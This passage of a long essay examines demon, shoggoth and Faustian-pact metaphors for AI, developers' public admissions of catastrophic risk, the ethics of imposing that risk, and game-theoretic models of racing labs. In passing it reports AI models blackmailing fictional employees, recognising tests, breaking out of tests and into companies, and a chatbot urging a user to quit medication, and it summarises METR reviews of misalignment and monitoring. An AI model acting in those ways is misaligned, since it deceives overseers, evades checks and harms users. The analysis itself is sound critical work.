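But the mask suggests that a real creature is hiding behind the polite answers, which is much less certain. In March 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong asked whether there was any evidence of a true identity underneath, or whether a model might be "masks all the way down". The writer Gwern replied that masks cannot do anything, so something must be wearing them. Lambert writes that the last stages of training might conceal a stable agent, select one of the many characters the model can play, or build a character in a system that has no single self.

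A concealed agent might be waiting for a chance to stop pretending, whereas if training only selects a character, the danger is that an unusual prompt will bring out a worse one. People often trick models into breaking their rules by getting them to play another character. The drawing fits both possibilities, so it can't be used to decide between them.

### Summoning ghosts

On 1 October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later worked at Tesla, published an essay called "Animals vs. Ghosts". lnebres's *speaking with ghosts* quotes its main claim, that research on the leading language models "is not about building animals. It is about summoning ghosts." Karpathy explained the comparison later that month in an interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. Evolution builds so much into an animal that a zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth. Developers cannot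 repeat evolution, so they train models to imitate what people have written on the internet. He called the results ghosts because they are fully digital and mimic humans.

Patel made the image more exact with a calculation in the same interview. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or words and pieces of words. The version with 70 billion weights can store only about 0.07 bits per token, far too little to hold the text. Karpathy called what remains "a hazy recollection" of the documents. A ghost in this sense is a blurred copy of many writers, with tendencies that neither they nor the engineers intended.

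Karpathy spoke of summoning to describe where a model's abilities come from, whereas Musk used the image to warn that people would lose control of a powerful being. In the interview, Karpathy complained that AI agents could not yet remember what people told them, and he expected that making them work properly would take about ten years. He used the phrase again when he summed up the year in December, in a discussion of training methods (hsu.cy, 2025).

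Others have applied the image of summoning to the use of chatbots. Marginal Revolution's *The Interface as Infernal Contract* describes ChatGPT's text box as "a summoning circle drawn in CSS" (the code that controls how web pages look) and says that the demon stirs when someone types "Hello". Despite its title, the piece describes no contract. It criticizes the empty box for becoming whatever the user wants, such as a therapist or a lover.

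### Christians who think the demon may be real

Rod Dreher, a conservative Christian author, uses the word "demon" literally. In 2023 he wrote about a video in which a father described his thirteen-year-old son's conversation with a chatbot that was supposed to imitate celebrities but claimed to be a demon. It told the boy that its father was Satan, that it was thousands of years old, and that it liked talking through AI because it had no body. It promised not to torture or kill him, and ended its sentences with smiley faces, according to Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?*.

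Dreher returned to the subject in June 2025, after the *New York Times* reported on people who believed that ChatGPT had put them in touch with other beings. He compared AI to the severed head in C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*, which scientists consult as an oracle while demons speak through it. *Are there really demons in the machine?* (Brown, 2025) quotes him as writing, "That's what I think AI might be, at least in part."

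The novelist Paul Kingsnorth, who practised Wiccan witchcraft before he became an Orthodox Christian, published *Against the Machine* in 2025. Christianity Today's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* summarises him as saying that the internet is a giant Ouija board and that AI is an invocation, not an invention. Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge* explains that Kingsnorth's Antichrist is "the Machine", a whole system of progress and technology whose body is the world's roads, cables and wires.

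The broadcaster Tucker Carlson came to the idea gradually. In May 2025 he said that AI was already beyond human control and was lying to its creators, "which suggests consciousness", according to Sportskeeda. In September he asked Altman whether ChatGPT was alive. Altman said no, because it does nothing unless someone asks (The Singju Post's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on Tucker Carlson Show* (2025)). That reason looked weaker after Claude's long unsupervised runs in 2026, though people had still assigned the models' task.

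Carlson discussed the subject most fully in October 2025 with Conrad Flynn, a television writer (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Flynn said that the British philosopher Nick Land believes people are building the demons of the Book of Revelation by building AI, and that Land approves. Flynn added that Musk had also talked of summoning the demon, and Carlson pointed out that Musk had at least been trying to raise the alarm.

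Flynn had said that people who take ketamine keep having visions of machines taking over. Carlson argued that strangers who see the same thing must be seeing something outside themselves. He also said that the occult always rests on "the same transaction", in which a spirit offers power to anyone who bows down to it. Like Marlowe, Carlson joined the two images by describing a demon that offers a bargain.

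The argument from visions is weak because one drug may well affect different brains in similar ways, and people who work in technology have mostly seen the same films about killer machines.

The argument from the boy's chatbot is not much better. RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025) reports that the boy asked the program whether it was a disembodied spirit and that, after some back and forth, it said it was a demon. A model trained on human writing has been trained on many stories about demons, and can continue one when a user starts it. A reply containing a secret that neither the boy nor the training data could have supplied would be far harder to explain, but the story includes no such reply.

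Christianity Today adds that Kingsnorth's claim sounds insane until one realises that the makers of AI do not fully understand it. This turns the shoggoth joke into an argument for the supernatural. But if nobody can trace how a model reached an answer, a demon is no more likely than any other hidden cause, and the training data is a cause everyone knows is there.

### Replies from other Christians

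None of this disproves the existence of demons, and the most interesting replies come from Christians who do not try to disprove it. First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT has no mind, then draws on what Augustine, the fifth-century bishop, wrote about diviners who read the future in the flight of birds. He thought the birds meant nothing, but that demons could exploit the diviner's wish to find a message in them. On this account, nobody can tell whether a demon is behind a particular chatbot, and a believer does not need to know. The danger comes from treating the output as a revelation, and the remedy is to give the machine less attention and trust.

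Dreher and Kingsnorth both compare AI to a Ouija board, but the comparison arguably supports this reply better than it supports their own view, because the usual explanation of a Ouija board is that the players move the pointer themselves without noticing.

In the *Church Times*, an Anglican newspaper, Brown retells one of the stories Dreher was responding to. A man recovering from a break-up asked ChatGPT whether he was living in a simulation. It said he was, and told him to give up his anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and see less of his family. He began to doubt ChatGPT only when it said he could fly. Brown thinks the question about demons might help people who already believe in spirits, because they would also know that some spirits lie. He himself blames the design. Companies build chatbots to flatter users and keep them talking, and people are quick to see a purpose behind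 anything that answers them.

Some Christians take positions in between. Addison Hodges Hart, who writes as an Orthodox Christian, does not rule out that spirits take advantage of abusive chatbot "friends". The Lost Word's *On Brainworms* suggests that automatically generated text can confront readers with a form or cluster of ideas that has power over them and resembles the demons of classical Christian thought. Kingsnorth also has critics on other grounds. Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* (2025) asks whether prophets of doom like him offer a coherent vision of the future.

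People can hold such beliefs without being ill. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* (Treasure, 2025) presents cases of spiritual belief about AI without the paranoia or delusions that clinicians associate with psychosis, although newspapers often call these cases "AI psychosis".

### Does occult language hide the people responsible?

Secular critics object instead that talk of demons can make human decisions look like fate. If a chatbot urges a man to stop taking his medicine, someone trained it, tested it and decided to release it.

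In *A Demon in a Box?*, Chess, who teaches media studies at the University of Georgia, develops this objection at length. She collects occult remarks about AI from 1977 onwards, when some of the field's founders joked that several colleagues traced their ancestry to the rabbi who made the golem. She suspects that mystical talk about superhuman AI helps companies attract investors. She also thinks fear of the demon in the box distracts people from whoever decides what goes into the box. She quotes the scholar Damien Patrick Williams, who says that binding magic performed on people against their will is called a curse.

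Chess goes too far when she calls any consideration of such AI a fiction that AI companies took from mythology and sold to investors. In tests run since she wrote, models have broken into real companies using methods nobody specified. But her point about power still holds, because the AI companies chose to run those tests.

Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* makes a similar case more angrily. It argues that Musk and others follow a religion of gods and "cybernetic demons" that also makes them rich, while the actual threat to ordinary people is that employers will use AI to cut wages and weaken workers.

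In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi keep the image of the monster but make it less exotic by arguing that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. The comparison is useful for assigning responsibility, because governments regulate markets and courts punish companies for what they do in them, even though nobody designed markets in detail or can predict them well.

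One defence of the language is that models are in fact opaque, which a plainer word such as "tool" obscures. Goujon and Ricci argue that the shoggoth lets people acknowledge together that they do not understand these systems, and that it has drawn outsiders into the debate about how to align AI with human values. Their history also includes a version of the drawing from January 2023 that blames the company directly. In a speech bubble, the masked monster says that it merely shows behaviours "engineered into my programming by my creators".

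The objection applies to some uses of the language but not others. Swanson's statement that Loab "haunts" pictures leaves out the people who built the system, as does the claim that a demon spoke through a chatbot. But Musk said that "we're" summoning the demon, and Karpathy also described developers as the summoners. Audiences usually blame a conjurer first when he calls up something he cannot predict, so this version of the image places responsibility on the developers.

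### What experiments have measured

Critics and defenders both assume that these words change what people think. Researchers have begun to study AI metaphors, but they have looked at other kinds.

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng 2025) examines the metaphors for AI that a nationally representative sample of Americans gave in more than 12,000 responses over twelve months. It identifies 20 dominant metaphors and measures how human, warm and competent people's descriptions made AI seem. Together, the metaphors and these impressions accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 percent in their willingness to use it. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to describe AI as human-like.

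Those are respectable figures for survey research, but they don't show whether calling AI a thief leads people to distrust it or whether people who already distrust it choose that metaphor.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles and then answered again. Four packets covered two kinds of AI system, each described in language that either did or did not make it sound human. A fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, contained articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI. The researchers included it to check whether a single reading session could produce a measurable change at all.

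Neither study tested pact or demon language. The Doomsday packet comes closest, but it differs from the others in both subject and wording, so a change in its readers' views could come from the dangers it describes rather than from any image. A proper test would give two groups the same facts about the same AI system, with the demon or the bargain in only one version, and ask how dangerous the system is, who is to blame for it and what governments should do. If Chess is right, readers of the demon version should blame the company less.

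## What the pact image says about developers who admit the danger

Marlowe's Faustus signs his deed after a devil has told him about hell. Critics who use the pact image say frontier developers are doing much the same, and since 2023 the developers have supplied much of the evidence by saying publicly that their work could end in catastrophe. But someone can admit a danger without admitting a fault, as a surgeon does when explaining the risks of an operation. The admissions support the pact image only if the developers know what they are accepting and have no right to accept it.

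### What developers have admitted

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with the replacement argument, that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, but he called it "the normal excuse."

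In May 2023, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter about the risk of human extinction from AI. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) collects other statements from that year. Sam Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025, according to Windows Central, Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction.

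Amodei published a fuller account, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. It considers AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, which he thought might be only a year or two away. He writes that training such a system is more like growing something than building it. He admits that Claude blackmailed fictional employees in an experiment, and that one version could tell when Anthropic was testing it. He calls the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability "a recipe for existential danger". But he denies that disaster is inevitable, or even probable, on theoretical grounds alone, and says that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good".

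Jacob Coxon was much harsher when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". His post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed when people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human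 extinction.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, wrote that his former colleague Coxon was correct. A reporter on the public television station TPT remarked that Coxon's former colleagues could have distanced themselves instead. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Gaydio reports that he considered the risk from present models low but was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

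By November the worry extended to models that already existed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how many employees share these fears. But the fears concern particular models, so they will be easier to check than a forecast for the next decade.

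### Do developers think they are doing wrong?

Coxon says neither company is acting responsibly. Häggström calls it morally impermissible to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone. He rejects the charitable explanation that the companies' leaders don't know about the risk, since they have talked about it so much. If the admissions are in effect confessions, we would expect developers to carry on even after some of their own warnings came true.

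Developers who admit the danger have largely carried on. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test, and on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The warnings had some effect, though, since Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training while they investigated such incidents.

By continuing their work, developers show that they accept the danger, but critics still have to show that accepting it is wrong. By Coxon's own account, people at Anthropic think the world will be safer if they build advanced AI first. They may be deceiving themselves, but their reasoning differs from that of Faustus, who does not claim that his pact protects anyone from a worse magician. Hinton's regret is closer to a confession, though he did the work he regrets when he thought the danger was decades away.

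### A bet they consider worth making

Amodei seems to think the gamble is a good one. He expects "a hugely better world" if people overcome the risks.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a measure of this attitude in February 2023, while working at OpenAI. *Should GPT exist?* defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02. The name fits because Faust also wanted knowledge. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction someone would tolerate from continued AI development, whatever the benefits.

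Someone making a considered bet should spend money to improve the odds and know when to stop. Anthropic does some of this. Its safety policy sets thresholds at which more capable models require more caution, and it publishes long reports on the risks. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models from July 2026 had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates research, though METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. A company can have good reasons to replace a poor measure, but a limit it can change itself doesn't constrain it much.

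The bet also depends on a solution that nobody has found. Nolan reports that both companies hope more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just set out in a blog post. Their executives add that more capable models usually follow users' intentions better, though failures can have worse consequences. This is a reason to expect fewer failures, but total harm may not fall, because each failure could do much more damage.

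Both companies also responded to the employees' fears in November. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model for internal use does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. One would expect these answers from people who think they are managing a risk, although "might" commits Anthropic to very little.

### A warning meant to bring regulation

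Amodei says another purpose of his essay was to "jolt people awake". He believes that "the only solution is legislation", because careful companies cannot protect the public from careless ones. In this respect, the essay resembles Weinberg's talk on nuclear power, which described a bargain so that society would build the institutions the bargain required. A developer with this aim should support binding rules even when they are costly, and should welcome outside inspection.

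Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that make large developers disclose more about their safety practices. Amodei wanted to start with transparency and add stricter rules as evidence accumulated, because heavy regulation can backfire and many of the companies subject to it doubt the danger. He also wrote that truly strong evidence would call for proportionately strong rules. The break-ins later in 2026 were the kind of evidence he was waiting for, at least about careless and unsupervised AI. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a draft Anthropic bill leaked that autumn was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

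Anthropic's record on inspection is also mixed. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October the company began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. A month earlier, Gaydio relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had chosen not to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its newest model before launch.

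The warnings have at least reached politicians. Darren Jones, who was chief secretary to former prime minister Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's estimate in a letter to Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, calling for a multinational AI treaty.

### The marketing charge

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Amodei's essay "a pitch deck" as well as a warning. A technology that could end civilisation must be extremely powerful, which makes it attractive to investors. Seventeen days after the essay appeared, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The article also argues that Amodei's remedies are too modest for someone who believes such a danger may be a year or two away.

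The dates prove little, since companies usually negotiate a deal of that size for longer than seventeen days. The complaint about the remedies is more convincing. Amodei answers that drastic rules would provoke a backlash unless there were stronger evidence for them. That may be true, but it is also convenient for a company that would have to obey the rules.

These admissions seem hard to explain as mainly advertising, which would probably stress the company's competence and come from people who stood to gain. Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he would not profit from a higher valuation. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, but his statement that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence would be an odd way to promote the company, especially while it was preparing to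 sell shares to the public.

Sincere fear can still help raise money. The New Republic does not accuse executives of simple hypocrisy, and argues that competition would trap them even if they wanted to stop. Marketing therefore explains why a company might tolerate alarming statements better than it explains why its researchers believe them. The executives' record is consistent with believing in the bet they are making while campaigning for rules weaker than their warnings would justify.

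### Do developers know the terms?

Faustus reads his deed aloud before handing it over, and he knows what he will give up and when. Developers know what kind of harm they fear, but they can't say with any precision how likely it is, even for models they have already built.

Anthropic's own ratings have become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company called the risk from misalignment low rather than very low. In the newer report, Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also lists ways it could be wrong. The models might have more hidden ability than Anthropic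 believes, their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic can detect.

METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and covered a single document. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

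METR's agreement offers some comfort, but its reason for agreeing is more worrying. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection is lost as its makers make it more capable.

METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's case on automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from such research was very low. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. The motive is understandable, but the public has to trust conclusions without seeing the grounds for them. Even the people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

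These doubts extend beyond one company. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

Developers therefore know less about their bargain than Faustus knows about his, and the public knows even less. This makes the comparison less exact but does not excuse the developers. Someone who signs a contract for other people without being able to read it is arguably more reckless than someone who reads it and signs only for himself.

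### Ten percent in ten years

Comparing Hubinger's figure with the risks that governments allow requires converting it to an annual rate. If the chance of extinction is the same each year, *h*, then the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives *h* ≈ 0.0105, or about 1 percent a year.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial hazards, says the highest risk it considers tolerable to impose on the public for the wider benefit of society is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. Hubinger's figure is about 100 times higher. Over ten years, the British limit is equivalent to about a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. Even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be about ten times the limit.

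The comparison is imperfect because Hubinger gave a personal judgement, whereas regulators can often use records of past failures. He also considers present models low-risk, so on his view the annual rate would start below 1 percent and rise later. But his estimate is not unusual. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Those answers had no ten-year deadline, so they imply a lower annual rate than Hubinger's.

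The British limit may also be too high for this purpose. It applies to each person's chance of dying, regardless of whether everyone would die at once, leaving nobody to recover or learn from the mistake.

### The ethics of risking everyone

Häggström's paper begins with a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing all four of them. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström then turns to Altman's decision about whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI released that same week. He notes that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, that the stakes are vastly greater, and that the driver at least asks the passengers first. He thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

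The point about the stakes needs more argument, because the possible benefits are greater too. Refusal is easy in the taxi story because the passenger would save only five minutes. If the passenger has forty years left to live, or about 21 million minutes, and values a minute saved as much as a minute lived, they should refuse any risk of death above about 1 in 4 million, but a larger benefit could justify a larger risk.

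Häggström does not say exactly how much risk would be acceptable. A 1 in a million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which he takes very seriously. But he does not condemn the risk on that calculation alone, because philosophers still disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. He does not need to settle that question, because he judges the actual risk from AI to be well into double-digit percentages, far above his own limit. He also argues that developers should have to show the risk is small before releasing a model. He does not think their tests can show this, because a model clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to deceive its testers.

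He also warns about Faust parameters. Suppose a developer accepts a 2 percent risk for one model, then for the next, and other companies do the same. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th. The risks probably are not independent, since one safe release is evidence about the next, but limiting the risk of each model still does not limit the total risk.

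Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it almost certainly would not, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. OpenAI similarly released GPT-4 in 2023, although it wrote that the model was only "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research.

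In both cases the people taking the risk were exposed to it themselves, unlike Goethe's Faust, who survives the deaths of Philemon and Baucis. That exposure gives developers a strong reason to be careful, but their interests still differ from everyone else's because they will also gain wealth and fame if AI goes well. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Philemon and Baucis also received an offer for their land, while the public has received no comparable offer for bearing the risks of AI.

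### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

Musk never argued at length for taking a dangerous gamble on AI, but Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Musk recommended in 2014, has since done so. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. A superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. It might also help prevent wars and protect people from engineered diseases, so a world without it would not be safe either.

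His simplest model assumes the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence lowered everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

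The argument does not depend on such long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would still be 33 percent. At Hubinger's 10 percent, the formula requires only about four and a half extra years. That is a modest gain to expect from a machine that could do medical research better than any human scientist. For a person who is dying now, even a few years' delay could be fatal.

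As with Musk's bet, the more important question is how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time while people go on dying of other causes. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is about eight months if the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and 2.6 years if that risk halves each year. If the initial risk is 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch immediately.

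The model produces these results because about 2.5 percent of people in it die in each year of waiting. If the risk of launching now is 10 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 7.8 percent. Developers who share Hubinger's estimate would have to ask whether another year of safety research could reduce the danger by roughly a fifth. He says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so a year might achieve much more than that or almost nothing.

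Bostrom often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He also says that a final judgement would have to consider other important factors. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was less cautious in his newsletter, where he introduced his summary of Bostrom's paper with the words "so we should go for it" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

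The largest omission is future generations, since Bostrom counts only people alive today. He acknowledges that concern for everyone who might ever live could justify very long delays. Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the result. With an initial risk of 50 percent and no progress on safety, launching at once is best in the basic model, but never launching is best if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before.

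An average also hides disagreements between people, who would all be subject to the same decision. If superintelligence would add 20 years to every life, the same formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 67 percent for someone with 10 years left and 22 percent for someone with 70.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people do not want what the model maximises. He expects they would find it absurd to be asked what chance of human extinction in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He adds that they also care about what happens after their deaths. He may be wrong about how people would answer, and finding out would require asking them.

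### Can benefit stand in for consent?

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy can refuse the operation. Häggström complains that the paper never mentions consent, even though the AI development it recommends would affect everyone.

Medicine's rule of informed consent is hard to apply to advanced AI because it lets each patient refuse. If every person on Earth had a veto, nobody could build anything that affected many people, but without that veto some would face the danger without having agreed to it. Häggström concedes this and asks for collective consent instead. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In his reply to Bostrom, he thinks it reasonable to ask for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population".

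A defender of Bostrom could answer that delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as someone who dies during a pause from a cancer that AI might have helped cure. Aaronson made a related point in 2023, when he asked who had given earlier inventors the right to release the printing press or the radio, and what right anyone had to take AI away. The printing press could not have killed everyone, but neither building AI nor delaying it leaves each person in control of their own fate. This is a good argument against giving every cautious person a veto, but it doesn't justify letting a company decide.

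Benefit can justify acting without consent when the people affected cannot be asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would probably agree. But the public can be asked, and polls that Häggström cites suggest that many people in Western countries want AI development to slow down. If a good enough expected result could replace consent, the surgeon could also operate on a conscious patient who had refused. Allen Kneese had made much the same objection to Weinberg's bargain.

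Governments also impose risks on people who object, such as when they license a chemical plant, but they normally do it under public rules, and voters can remove them. AI companies answer mainly to their owners and customers, and a customer who buys a chatbot subscription does not give other people a say. So the possible medical benefits are a serious reason for the public to accept some risk, and might persuade a majority, but they do not entitle a developer to accept it on the public's behalf. Häggström would start with strict regulation in the United States, where the leading companies are, followed by binding international agreements. He admits this would be very hard to achieve.

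## Whether a pact describes a race between developers

Marlowe's Faustus has no competitors. If another scholar in Wittenberg also sold his soul, Faustus would be no worse off, and he could send Mephistopheles away without worrying that a rival would get the magic first. AI companies say they can't stop so freely, because their rivals would build the technology anyway.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down automated AI research. They explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Musk reportedly gave Cursor's staff much the same reason for hurrying.

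Competitors in a race are under pressure to move faster or take less care because the others might, which can lead to a result that none of them wanted. If AI developers are in such a race, the Faust story may put the blame in the wrong place, because it is about one man's bad decision.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

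A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, because its own AI is worth *s* on average and an equally safe rival's is worth only *s*(1 − *e*). The team therefore gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely for no benefit, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If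 the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and two teams, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the chance of disaster would rise to 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, to *e* = 0.5, the risk falls to zero.

Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. When *μ* = 2, two teams with full enmity are completely safe if neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If each learns only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

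Enmity matters for judging the companies because it depends on what each team thinks of the others. A developer who describes a rival's victory as a catastrophe is helping to produce the race as well as reporting on it. The description may still be accurate. Musk and his co-founders had reasons to fear a dictatorship run by DeepMind, and people have reasons to fear one run by a government.

The model is limited to one race with one winner, and no team can drop out. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm gets a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally. The model also leaves out payoffs for people outside the race.

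The finding about information also depends on teams acting separately. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance, and find that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Both results can be right, because a team that sees a rival close behind is tempted to cut corners, while two teams that have agreed to slow down need to see each other's progress to know whether the agreement is working. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

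### Two labs and a prize

A smaller invented example shows when a race traps its competitors. Two labs each choose to be careful or fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100 if its AI works, and the loser gets nothing. A careful winner causes a disaster 5 percent of the time, and a fast winner 20 percent. If there is a disaster, each lab loses *L*. If both labs make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one is fast, it wins 90 percent of the time.

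When both labs are careful, each collects the prize with probability 0.5 × 0.95, so its average payoff is 47.5 − 0.05*L*. If only one lab is fast, it collects the prize with probability 0.9 × 0.8. The chance of disaster is then (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.05), or 18.5 percent, so the fast lab's average payoff is 72 − 0.185*L*. The careful lab faces the same chance of disaster but has only a 9.5 percent chance of the prize.

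| Lab A | Lab B | Chance of disaster | A's payoff if *L* = 100 | A's payoff if *L* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 18.5% | 53.5 | 35 |
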